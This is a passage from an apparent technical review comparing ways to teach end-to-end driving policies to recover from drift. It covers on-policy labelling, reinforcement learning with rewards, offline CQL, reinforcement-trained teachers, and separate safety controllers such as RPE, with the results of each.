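*OPTED* (2026), which shares several authors with *RoaD*, tests this trade-off. It lets the policy drive without guidance and takes the labels from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher works from the simulator's state, so training it requires no camera images. Each round adds 32 new drives to a store of the latest 512, so a drive drops out after 16 rounds, whereas DAgger would keep it forever.

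With equal training budgets, two camera policies scored higher when trained with OPTED than with cloning or a variant called RoaD-recovery. LTFv6's driving score rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, and VaVAM's from 3.9% to 37.1%. The paper attributes the advantage over RoaD-recovery to unguided driving and to better labels than that variant's targets, which come from hand-written rules and are often unsafe. The two methods differ in both respects, so the comparison can't show which matters more. The policies were still far from safe. In another of the paper's evaluations, LTFv6 went from one infraction every 140 m to one every 210 m.

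comma.ai's *Learning to Drive from a World Model* obtains its labels in another way. A world model is a network trained on driving video to predict what the camera will see next, given how the car moves. The policy drives inside these predictions, so its mistakes change the images it receives. The world model also gets to see where the human driver was a few seconds later, and it predicts a path from the car's present position to that point. This path becomes the label. It resembles NVIDIA's two-second return, except that it starts from a position the policy reached by itself. Because one network produces both the images and the label, an error in how it pictures an off-centre car could affect both, and the policy would have no other source to correct it.

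### Correcting openpilot on its own mistakes

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed ablations. The team adapted openpilot's driving model to follow routes through streets reconstructed from real recordings. The shipped model keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. The team left the model's vision network unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters.

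The team first trained on human recordings, some perturbed by up to 1 m and a few degrees, and then ran five rounds of DAgger. In each round, the latest policy drove through every training scene, and the team retrained the shipped model on all the data collected so far.

A program generates the corrective labels from the map. It takes the centre line of the route, shifts it by up to half a metre to match where the human drove in the lane, and computes a smooth curve from the car's position back to that line. The curve takes 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². The program gives no label if the car is more than 5 m or 60 degrees off the line, or if the curve would pass closer to an obstacle than the human did. The team also discards the rest of a drive after its first infraction. Like SimScale's filters, these rules leave the policy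 with few examples of the hardest recoveries.

In two of the five rounds, the policy received no path to follow. Training only penalised plans that came within 30 cm of a road edge or another road user.

Gao and colleagues tested each stage on 433 other scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m from its route corridor. Otherwise, it scored up to 1, depending on progress.

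| Stage | Mean score | Scenes scoring zero | Left the road or route | Hit something in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped openpilot model | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After five on-policy rounds | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

The largest gain came before any on-policy training, partly because the shipped model could not receive a route. But the on-policy rounds removed most of the remaining departures from the road or route. They helped most in turns, raising average scores by 0.30 for left turns and 0.38 for right turns. LaWanle's tests had also found current models weakest at junctions. Most of the on-policy improvement came in the first two rounds, and the fifth made no measurable difference.

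The team then removed one ingredient at a time from the final training:

- Without the samples that carried a computed way back, the score fell by 0.117, most of what the five rounds had added.
- Without the perturbed recordings, it fell by 0.063, even though all the on-policy data remained.
- Without the samples that had only the clearance penalty, it hardly changed. When there was no teacher at all, though, those samples were worth 0.111.

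The second result suggests that perturbation is still useful when on-policy data is available. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that perturbations cover the area around every recorded frame, while on-policy drives cover only the places that earlier policies reached. The two methods seem to complement each other.

The source of the label also mattered. In an earlier version of the system, adding direct imitation of the human recordings from the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. A recording shows what the human did from a different position and at a different moment in the traffic, which may be wrong for a car that has drifted. Any method that takes its corrections from the human's path faces this problem, though RoaD and comma.ai adjust that path to the car's position.

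The scores are probably somewhat inflated because the team chose its recipe using the same 433 scenes, and several comparisons rest on a single training run. The adapted model also improved on two other simulators without further training, although one shared some source recordings with the training data.

Collisions with things in front stayed at 15 throughout the on-policy rounds. The teacher's labels corrected the car's path and sometimes raised its speed, but never lowered it. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the team could compare timing, the policy had got ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. On-policy training corrected the kind of error its teacher labelled. The team did not test whether labelling braking too would have prevented these crashes.

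## The view that recovery must be learned from consequences

Every remedy so far gives the policy an answer to copy, from a person, a formula or a program. Good answers are often hard to find once the car is off the human path, because the recording doesn't show what the driver would have done there, and a program that computes the way back covers only the mistakes its designer thought of. For instance, the answers computed to train openpilot never included slowing down.

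Reinforcement learning can train a policy without showing it the correct action for each situation. A developer defines rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or leaving the road. The policy then tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Most teams keep some imitation in the training so that the car still drives like a person. Their experiments show large reductions in collisions but offer much less evidence that rewards teach a car to return to its lane.

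### A correction nobody demonstrated

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s with a heading error of half a degree to the left and has not learned to correct it. Its policy now varies the steering slightly at random, and a simulator runs the next ten seconds three times. The car loses one point for each second it spends more than a metre from the lane centre.

In the first run, the random variation is zero. The car drifts outward at 0.17 m/s and loses about 4 points. In the second, the variation adds 0.1 m/s to the left and the car loses about 6. In the third, it adds 0.1 m/s to the right, so the car is only 0.7 m out after ten seconds and loses nothing. Only the third run did better than the average reward of −3.3, so training makes its steering more likely and the steering from the other two less likely, without anyone telling the policy which way to steer.

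But on this quiet road, the policy can avoid the penalty with a constant nudge to the right, which cancels the heading error without teaching the car to correct an offset. If gusts also push the car to both sides, a constant nudge no longer works, and the policy has to steer according to the car's offset. Trial and error can therefore teach recovery only if the simulated drives include situations that require it.

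### The training loop and its objective

A typical system repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The policy drives through a simulated scene until the scene ends or something goes wrong.
2. The simulator gives each step a reward.
3. The training program passes each reward back to earlier actions, because a crash usually begins some seconds before the impact. Many systems use a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come.
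4. An update makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this step, limits how far one update can change the policy.

Between these updates, the system can also train on human recordings. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combine the two aims in one quantity to maximise:

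J = E over the policy's drives [Σ γ^t r_t] + λ × E over recordings [log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected reward r over the policy's own drives. The second is the log loss from cloning with its sign reversed, where a is the human's action in situation s. The reward is often a weighted sum as well, for example:

r = w_p × progress − w_c × collision − w_o × off-road − w_d × distance from the human's path

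Each setting involves a trade-off:

- A large λ keeps the driving human-like, while a small one leaves the policy freer to find corrections, and also to swerve. Waymo's summary of *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes the reward as something to fall back on where there are no demonstrations. The division is not clean, though, because the same network has to serve both terms.
- The discount γ sets how much the future matters. The half-degree car takes ten seconds to reach the lane line. With γ = 0.95 and ten decisions a second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for 0.6% of its value. With γ = 0.99 and five decisions a second, it counts for 61%.
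- Raising w_p relative to w_c and w_o makes the car faster and less cautious.
- A large w_d penalises drift early, before it causes a crash, but it also penalises a sensible detour that the human didn't take.

The loop also needs a starting policy. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes the "cold-start problem", in which a policy that begins by acting at random rarely produces a drive worth rewarding. Its solution is to have the policy choose from a fixed list of trajectories and learn from the scores of all of them. Many other teams start from a cloned policy, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that cloned policies tend to stay close to the demonstrations, and training can't reinforce a manoeuvre that the policy never tries. A clone that hasn't learned to correct its drift would have to steer back by accident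 before training could reinforce the recovery.

### Waymo's hardest one per cent

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving, cut into ten-second scenes. They grouped the scenes by a classifier's estimate of how likely each was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove through it again. The policy received processed positions instead of camera images.

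The reward covered only safety, penalising the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. Training used eight updates from rewards for each update from recordings. The table shows results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and the last column compares the distance it covered with the distance the human covered.

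| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Rewards and imitation | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the study, the combined method reduced failures on the hardest group by more than 38% compared with MGAIL and by 55% compared with plain cloning. MGAIL also lets the policy drive during training, but trains it only to resemble the human. The improvement over MGAIL therefore suggests that rewards help beyond the benefit of on-policy practice.

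Across all scenes, the combined policy did no better than MGAIL and covered less of the route. This supports the idea that rewards help most where good demonstrations are scarce.

Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by type. Leaving the road accounted for 2 of the combined policy's failures and 8 of MGAIL's. But the combined policy had 7 collisions that followed a bad merge or a move into the wrong lane, while MGAIL had none. These counts show each type's share of the failures, not how often it occurs, but they are consistent with how the reward works. A car that is well clear of the road edge and other vehicles gets the same reward in any lane, so it can learn which lane to return to only from the imitation term.

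### Trial and error in reconstructed streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of training to a policy that drives from camera images. They first trained the policy to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving, then made neural reconstructions of 4,305 risky clips from dense traffic, using 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing. The policy chooses a sideways move of up to 75 cm and a forward move of up to 15 m for the next half-second.

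RAD penalizes the policy for hitting a moving or stationary object, for straying more than 2 m from the human's path, and for pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human's heading. Any of these events ends the drive. Because such penalties are infrequent, RAD adds losses that indicate which way to correct. If the car has strayed to the left, for instance, training raises the probability of every move further to the right. These losses act as a corrective label that gives the direction to steer but not the amount, so RAD doesn't learn from consequences alone. The collision rate was 8.9% with the added losses and 24.9% without them, which is slightly worse than with imitation only.

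The team also varied the ratio of reward updates to imitation updates. Converted from rates to numbers of test scenes, the results were:

| Reward updates : imitation updates | Collisions | Strayed more than 2 m | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 | 13 | 0.24 m |
| 2 : 1 | 46 | 17 | 0.27 m |
| 4 : 1 | 30 | 14 | 0.26 m |
| 8 : 1 | 42 | 15 | 0.32 m |
| Rewards only | 48 | 22 | 0.35 m |

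At the best ratio, collisions fell by more than 60%, but the car strayed from the path about as often as before. RAD strayed far less often than VADv2, an earlier cloned policy, but that advantage did not come from rewards, because RAD's own imitation-only version also strayed far less often than VADv2.

This comparison may slightly understate the benefit, because a car that collides has no chance to stray later. Among drives without a collision, about 8.5% ended in a position or heading deviation with imitation only, compared with 6.8% at the best ratio, which is still a small difference. Gao and colleagues have good evidence that rewards helped the car avoid other traffic, but not that they helped it return to its path.

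NVIDIA's AlpaGym, released in June 2026, makes this kind of training available as open-source software. It connects a policy to AlpaSim, the simulator in which AutoE2E's model left the road. By default it uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several outputs for the same situation with their group average, much like the three runs on the straight road, so it needs no critic. NVIDIA's guide starts from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, and suggests this simple reward:

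reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

If progress runs from 0 to 1 and distance is in metres, a car 2 m off the path loses only 0.02 points, a fiftieth of what it earns for completing the route. Sideways drift would then affect training mainly when it leads to a crash or takes the car off the road. NVIDIA's guide recommends adding terms for whatever failures appear in the simulator, so a developer who wants better lane recovery can reward it directly. The guide doesn't test whether this works.

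### Learning from rewards without a simulator

*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) tests offline reinforcement learning, which applies rewards to existing recordings. It compares two policies with the same network design, both trained on about 200,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public motion data set. One used cloning and the other used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the future reward, Q, of each action.

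Training with rewards can teach a policy things from recordings that cloning misses. Suppose half the drivers who are 30 cm off centre steer back and the other half carry straight on. A clone that minimises squared error learns to steer back half as strongly as the drivers who corrected. If the reward falls with distance from the route, as it did here, steering back leads to a higher reward, and CQL can learn to prefer it.

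One danger is that the network will overestimate the value of an action nobody took, since no recording contradicts it. CQL counters this with a penalty:

α × (log Σ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action))

The sum runs over possible actions a. With just two actions, if the recorded one has a value of 1 and the untried one a value of 3, the bracket equals 2.1. If the untried action's value falls to 0, the bracket shrinks to 0.3. Training therefore shrinks the bracket by lowering the values of untried actions, which keeps the policy close to what drivers did. As a result, CQL has little information about how to recover from a departure larger than any in the recordings.

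In closed-loop tests on 1,000 new scenes, the CQL policy had a success rate of 54.4%, compared with 17.3% for the best clone. Its collision rate was 4.1%, compared with 31.1% for the clone. Departures from the road are the measure closest to recovery, but the clone left the road in only seven scenes and the CQL policy in none, so there was little room to improve. In one of Guillen-Perez's two example scenes of recovery, the clone drifts off course on a straight road while the CQL policy completes the drive.

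Both policies received ten points from the path the human later drove, and these points could have guided the car back as target points do. The CQL policy also failed to reach its goal in nearly half the scenes, so its low collision rate may partly reflect drives in which the car made little progress.

### A teacher that never copied a driver

The reinforcement-learning teachers behind some on-policy methods can also replace human trajectories. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at Xiaomi's electric-car division trained a 5.7-million-parameter teacher from random initial parameters, giving it access to the simulator's true state. The teacher trained in simulations built from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, with up to 196,608 simulations running at once and each lasting up to 22 seconds.

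Recordings of human driving still supplied the starting positions and much of the traffic, and the teacher's training goals were points that the human driver later reached. The teacher in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) controls many vehicles on nuPlan's maps and uses no recorded trajectories, starting positions or goals. The vehicles start from lane centre lines and receive artificial goals 20 to 100 m ahead. A policy with random initial parameters drives badly at first, so it probably gets much more practice off the path than a good clone would.

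DriveZero's camera policy, the student, learned from this teacher without driving. For each recorded frame, the teacher drove ahead from the human's position, and the student learned to predict the teacher's path from the human's camera images. This training was much like behavior cloning, since it used images from the expert corridor, but the student copied the teacher instead of the human.

In an ablation on recorded scenes, the student scored 93.92 when trained on human trajectories, 93.61 when trained on the teacher's, and 94.41 when the teacher also drove towards alternative goals from the same starting points. In this test, the advantage over human data came from the extra variety rather than from better driving on the original routes.

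The results on navhard are more relevant to recovery, because its rendered half puts the car off the human's path. The Xiaomi team trained a second student with the teacher's labels, this time adding SimScale's displaced scenes. On the rendered half, the overall score rose from 60.8 to 69.1, the score for staying on the road from 89.2 to 95.6, and the lane-keeping score from 57.2 to 59.9. On the half with real images, the overall score fell from 84.1 to 82.3. The improvement off the path therefore came from combining the teacher with displaced scenes.

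The team's results also include GigaPixel, an earlier system whose student drives for itself and receives corrections from a reinforcement-trained teacher. GigaPixel scored 63.5 on the rendered half, higher than DriveZero without the displaced scenes, but only 77.8 on the real half. This fits the view that practice off the path matters more for recovery than the quality of the teacher, though the systems differ in many ways.

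The Xiaomi team has also used the teacher to drive real cars in traffic, with the cars' perception systems supplying its inputs. The team demonstrated the system on a crowded urban road but published no failure rates.

### When bad driving earns a good reward

A policy trained to maximise a reward will exploit any gap between that reward and what the developer wanted. Waymo's rewards-only policy was not rewarded for making progress, and it covered 71% of the human's distance. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one example it slowed inside a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the combined policy drive farther with little loss of safety, but a large one caused more failures.

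The reward weights can also favour a dangerous choice. With NVIDIA's example reward, a manoeuvre that raises progress from 0.8 to 1 gains 0.2 points, while a collision costs 10. The manoeuvre therefore raises the average reward if it adds less than a 2% risk of collision, even though few people would accept a risk close to 2% to save a little time. A developer can increase the collision penalty, but the highest-scoring policy may then be one that hardly moves. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that teams usually tune such weights by hand, and that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits an easy component.

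DriveZero's reward makes that harder by multiplying its measures of driving quality:

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆)

The penalty for a serious event such as a collision is h, d is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort, and 110 is the number of steps in a full drive. If five scores are perfect and one is zero, the product is zero, whereas the average would be 0.83. But the product penalizes only failures that the six scores measure. The teacher scored 18.2 and 10.9 out of 100 on one of the benchmark's comfort measures on the two halves of navhard, although its overall score was higher than that of most other systems.

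An imitation term helps a policy learn qualities that are hard to write into a reward, such as smooth steering and ordinary lane use. It helps least off the human path, where there are few demonstrations. A reward for recovery would therefore need to include returning to the lane and staying there, as well as avoiding a crash.

### Traffic and images that mislead

RAD and the Waymo study both replayed other vehicles' recorded movements, so a replayed driver will not brake for a car that is late returning to its lane. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for their combined policy, the policy's car departed from the recording and another vehicle then hit it. Training on such events may make a policy too cautious, while training with simulated drivers who always give way could teach it to force its way back.

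DriveZero's teacher trained on an equal mix of replayed traffic and vehicles that follow a simple car-following rule. The simulator adds a late-arriving vehicle only if the policy's car is within 5 m of the human's position and about 20 degrees of the human's heading, so that other cars don't appear on top of it. For its real cars, the Xiaomi team also used self-play, in which the learning policy drives some of the other vehicles. Self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the test's traffic following the same simple rule. A policy can therefore do well on the test by learning how one simulator's vehicles drive.

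With camera-based training, as with perturbed images, the policy may learn to use rendering faults as steering cues. None of these experiments shows that this happened, but RAD's tests might not reveal it because its test scenes use the same kind of reconstruction as its training scenes.

Gao and colleagues end each training drive once the car is 2 m or 40 degrees off the human path, because the images usually become noisy beyond that point. This removes many of the worst images, but the policy never practises returning from further out. The researchers also report that their reconstructions are weak for pedestrians, low light and viewpoints the recording car never captured.

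A teacher that learns from the simulator's state avoids rendering faults, but its student still needs off-path images, which in DriveZero came from reconstructions. How much a fault matters depends on what it changes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that simulated futures should above all preserve whatever affects the reward, such as collisions and other drivers' reactions. By that standard, a blurred shopfront does little harm, but a missing kerb could teach the policy that leaving the road is safe.

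### The price of practice

DriveZero's teacher trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, or about 2,000 processor-hours. KE:SAI's cloned policy took less than 200 processor-hours, though the processors may not be comparable. If each of the teacher's 2,400 training rounds used a full set of drives, the teacher accumulated about 2.9 million hours of simulated driving, more than six times the size of Waymo's data set.

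That was practical because the teacher is small and needs no images. Camera-based training needs more memory and storage. Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't fit on a single graphics processor for AlpaGym training, and NVIDIA's full set of scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes. The talk that KE:SAI summarised suggests that some of these resources may replace data collection. Concentrating practice on difficult scenes, as Waymo did, takes fewer resources. With both rewards and imitation, the policy's failure rate in the most difficult group of scenes was 2.59% when it trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes, compared with 3.72% when it trained on all of them.

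## The view that a separate controller should do the recovering

Retraining a policy to recover can make it worse at things it already does well. Supporters of the fifth view would leave an imitation-trained policy alone wherever it drives safely. When it is about to fail, a second system corrects its output or takes over, brings the car back to a situation the policy can handle, and then returns control. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes a similar arrangement in the production Mercedes-Benz CLA, which runs an AI driving system alongside a conventional safety system. Kani gives no figures on recovery.

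In simulation, separate controllers have prevented many crashes without changing the original policy. But a controller must detect trouble early enough, often with the same imperfect view of the road as the policy, and return control when the car is in a state the policy can handle.

### Safe now and safe later

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, define precisely when a second system should step in. Their method, Recoverability Policy Editing (RPE), relies on two sets of states, where a state includes the car's position and motion and the traffic around it:

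- The feasible set contains every state from which the original policy, left in control, would stay safe for ever.
- The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some correction could bring the car safely back into it in a finite time.

The constant u measures how much one mistake can add to the loss if an expert then takes over. The recoverable set contains the states from which a takeover can still succeed.

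The half-degree car with the fading correction shows the difference. Its heading error moves it left at 0.17 m/s, and its correction weakens beyond half a metre and disappears at 1 m. Suppose the car becomes unsafe when its centre reaches the lane line, 1.75 m from mid-lane. The policy keeps the car in its lane from anywhere up to 0.65 m left of centre, and from anywhere on the right, because there the heading error brings the car back. All these positions are in the feasible set.

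When the car is 0.7 m to the left, it is still well inside its lane, but under the policy it will cross the line about eight seconds later. A controller that steers right can easily prevent this, so the position is recoverable.

A controller cannot recover from some states. Suppose a gust leaves the car 1.25 m left of centre and still moving outward, and the controller can slow that sideways motion by 3 m/s². At 1 m/s, the car stops 1.42 m from the centre and can return. At 2 m/s, it needs another 0.67 m to stop but has only 0.5 m of room.

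A state can also lie outside both sets even though a different policy could continue safely from it. In Guan and Li's example, this is true of some positions on a motorway ramp, from which the car can't get back to the part of the main road where the original policy is safe.

### Working backwards from the lane line

To find the feasible set, RPE starts by treating every state that is safe at the moment as feasible (F = 1). It then repeatedly removes states from which the policy's next action leads to a state it has already ruled out:

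F_new(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, and otherwise F_old(next state under the original policy)

With one-second steps, the first round on the one-lane road removes positions more than 1.58 m to the left, because from there the car would drift over the line within a second. The second round lowers the limit to 1.40 m and the third to 1.23 m. After ten rounds the limit is 0.67 m, and it approaches 0.65 m with further rounds.

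A second calculation works outwards from the feasible set. It gives each state a score G:

G(s) = 1 if s is feasible, 0 if s is unsafe, and otherwise β × the highest G that any action can reach next

The discount β is slightly below 1, so G falls with each step the car needs to return. Suppose β is 0.9 and the best correction moves the car inward at 0.25 m/s. A car 1.15 m out returns to the feasible set in two seconds, so G is 0.81. A car 1.65 m out needs four seconds, so G is 0.66. G is zero if no action can bring the car back.

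RPE then adds a correction δ to the original policy π:

edited action = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s)

The gate g is either 0 or 1. While it is 0, the car follows the original policy exactly. The gate switches to 1 when the car leaves the feasible set but can still return, and back to 0 once the car has returned.

Neural networks estimate F and G, and reinforcement learning trains the correction while the original policy stays frozen. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps small fluctuations in F from switching the correction on and off. Because the reward for training G is 1 for returning and 0 for failing, G estimates the chance of recovery, and the gate can open when that estimate is only about one in ten. If G is below 0.1 while the gate is closed, the original policy keeps driving, so a developer would need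 to add something like emergency braking for those cases.

### What happened in 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li tested RPE in closed loop on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy caused a collision or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, the team also retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning. Converted from rates to numbers of scenarios, the results were:

| Policy | Original failures that remained | New failures | All failures |
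|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244 | – | 244 |
| Edited by RPE | 127 | 13 | 140 |
| Fully retrained | 133 | 593 | 726 |

RPE repaired 117 of the 244 failures, which Guan and Li report as a 48% reduction in safety incidents. Counting the 13 new failures, the total fell by 43%.

In the scenarios that the original policy had driven safely, the average overall score and the scores for risk, comfort, efficiency and compliance all changed by less than half a point out of 100. The correction was active 1.2% of the time in those scenarios and 39% of the time in the scenarios where the original policy had failed.

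The retrained policy fixed almost as many failures but caused far more new ones. This is good evidence for making corrections only in the states that need them, but the retrained policy was a weak baseline because it was trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed. Waymo's team and RAD's developers kept ordinary human driving in their training.

In one scenario, the original policy slows for a red light and collides with a vehicle coming from the side. The edited policy speeds up and passes with about half a metre to spare, after three interventions totalling 2.1 seconds. The car crashes if either of the first two is removed. The definition of "safe" covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so speeding up towards a red light does not count as unsafe.

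The results don't show how many of the repaired failures began with gradual drift, because Guan and Li don't separate road departures from collisions. They also don't say whether they trained the original policy by imitation.

### What the theorem assumes

Guan and Li prove that RPE keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that the current state and the car's action fully determine the next state, and that the system has an exact description of both sets. Under those assumptions, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions, since a recoverable state is one from which the car can return safely.

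The tested system has only estimates of the two sets. It learns F from drives of limited length, and if a drive ends without a failure, every state along it counts as safe. In the one-lane example, a five-second drive that starts 0.7 m left of centre would teach the network that this position is safe, even though the car would cross the line three seconds after the drive ends.

Other drivers also make decisions that the car can't observe in advance. In the red-light scenario, the gate closed at 9.9 seconds because F had risen above 0.9. The side vehicle started moving at 11.3 seconds, and the gate soon opened again. The car crashed without that second intervention, so the original policy could not have continued safely from 9.9 seconds. The 127 remaining failures show that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of the system Guan and Li tested, though they don't contradict the theorem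 itself.

### When the car is already skidding

RPE adjusts the planned path and relies on another controller to follow it. A car sliding on ice may be unable to follow any ordinary path. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a controller for such cases. They first trained it to race in simulation, where it learned to take corners in a deliberate slide. They then continued its training with rewards for regaining control quickly.

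In simulation, the controller recovered from 109 of 294 loss-of-control states. A version trained only on recovery recovered from 94, and giving that version a wider range of starting states did not help. Stanley, a standard path tracker that steers according to the car's heading error and distance from the path, recovered from 38.

The team then tested the controller on a real one-tenth-scale car with slippery 3D-printed covers over its tyres. A person first made the car skid by remote control while the team recorded the commands. The team adjusted the commands until they produced a useful starting state, then replayed them from the same position before each run. When the replay ended, either the learned controller or Stanley took over. The same commands did not produce exactly the same skid each time, so the team aimed for 30 runs per controller from each of three starting states.

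| Starting state | Typical sideslip | Typical rate of turn | Learned controller recovered | Stanley recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45° per second | 30 of 30 (100%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Medium | 19° | 92° per second | 28 of 29 (97%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Hard | 28° | 120° per second | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The car counted as recovered only if it was nearly straight and stable and had never strayed more than 1.1 m from the middle of the path. Stanley only steers, while the learned controller could also change speed, which may explain part of the difference.

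These results show that a learned controller can regain control of a small car from states where a simple path tracker fails, but they provide little evidence about whether it could rescue a camera-based imitation policy. The tests did not include an imitation policy. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position and motion, and the path was straight. The controller took over at a fixed moment, so the system did not have to detect that the car needed rescuing. The car stopped after each recovery, so Ilie and colleagues did not test handing control back.

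When a cloned policy drifts slowly out of its lane, the tyres still grip, so a simple path tracker could probably bring the car back if it had the lane's position.

### Stopping is not recovering

A second system can avoid many collisions just by braking, but the car may then stay where it is. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a frozen policy's planned paths against a set of rules. The team tested it with the SparseDriveV2 policy in CARLA, on a benchmark of ordinary routes and matching routes with unusual situations.

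Adding the rule check cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the system had no alternative when it rejected a plan. Independent perception then raised success to 74.0%, and adding a recovery planner raised it to 83.4%. This planner uses a vision-language model to choose manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle. Moving past obstacles carries risks that braking does not, and collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Choosing manoeuvres at random gave slightly less success than braking alone.

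Requests to the default vision-language model typically took 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel more than 90 m. Such a planner could free a car stuck behind an obstacle, but it is too slow to correct a car leaving its lane.

### Noticing the departure in time

Many monitors predict only a short time ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes one that predicts the states a system could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any are unsafe. On the one-lane road, a monitor that predicted two seconds ahead would react when the car was 1.4 m from the centre. With an exact feasible set, the problem would be detectable at 0.65 m, when a gentle correction would still be enough.

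If the second system intervenes early, it may interrupt driving that would have turned out well. When *RoG-DAgger* collects training data, its expert leaves the policy in control as long as normal braking would still prevent a collision, and takes over only near the estimated point of no return. This gives the policy practice with difficult recoveries in simulation, but on the road a small error in that estimate could make the takeover too late.

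Requiring a warning to persist reduces false alarms but can also delay a response. In one AutoAgent0 comparison, a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty would slow the car only after three consecutive warnings. The warnings did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. In another case, a monitor signaled for braking as animals crossed the road, but the system chose the policy's original plan because that plan scored higher.

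RPE's gate never opened in about 42 of the 244 scenarios in which the original policy had failed. The networks may have failed to detect the danger or classified the car as unrecoverable. In roughly 85 others, the correction was active at some point but the drive still failed. Earlier or more reliable detection might therefore help, but better corrections are needed too.

### When the monitor shares the policy's blind spots

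RPE's feasibility network receives the original policy's internal features instead of the raw sensor data. This saves computation, but if those features don't record that the car is off centre, the network can't detect it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains this problem for safety filters that use a learned summary of the scene. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same summary, the filter must either allow both or refuse both.

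Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed that a safety controller can fail when its sensors can't detect a hazard in time. In one task, a robot arm had to lift a pan before the wax in it overheated. The controller failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but succeeded every time when it also had an infrared camera. In a second task, a camera could show spilled rice but not whether an opaque bottle was full before the robot tipped it. Black ice and a pedestrian behind a van could cause similar failures in driving.

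Independent perception helps only as far as it is accurate. When the AutoAgent0 team replaced its system's perception output with the simulator's true data, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. Rule checks are also less reliable where visibility is poor. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which checks a diffusion planner's paths before the car follows them, reports that wrong approvals and wrong rejections were more common in high-risk scenes, especially at junctions with a blocked view.

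### Taking over and handing back

A takeover can disturb the car's motion. On another benchmark, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. If the two systems disagree about the best path, frequent switching can make the car swerve. *ExecDiffuser* reports that a fixed rule favouring the previous plan reduced switching but delayed the response to hazards. An adaptive rule reduced switching without that delay.

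*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) sets explicit conditions for a language-model driving policy to hand over to a backup controller. Once the backup takes over, it must stay in control for a minimum time. It drives 40% slower, keeps 5 m behind other vehicles and makes no automatic lane changes. It may steer up to 20% beyond the normal limit to get back on course, but can use only 60% of the normal maximum throttle. The conditions for a takeover never occurred on the benchmark, so none of this was really tested. The system's measured effect came entirely from limits on steering and throttle during normal driving.

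Handing control back may be particularly difficult with a policy that copies its own recent motion. Suppose the backup returns control while the car is turning at 3 degrees per second. The copying policy from the earlier yaw-rate example keeps 95% of its previous yaw rate at each tenth of a second, so it would turn the car almost 6 more degrees before the turn died away. A position in mid-lane could therefore be feasible when the car is driving straight but infeasible right after a recovery. A feasibility network trained only on the original policy's uninterrupted drives might miss this difference, so its training should also include drives that begin immediately after a handover.

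## What scoring against recorded human driving can show

The easiest way to check whether any of these remedies works is an open-loop test on recorded drives. At each recorded moment, the policy uses the sensor data to propose a path for the next few seconds, and software measures how far that path is from the one the human drove.

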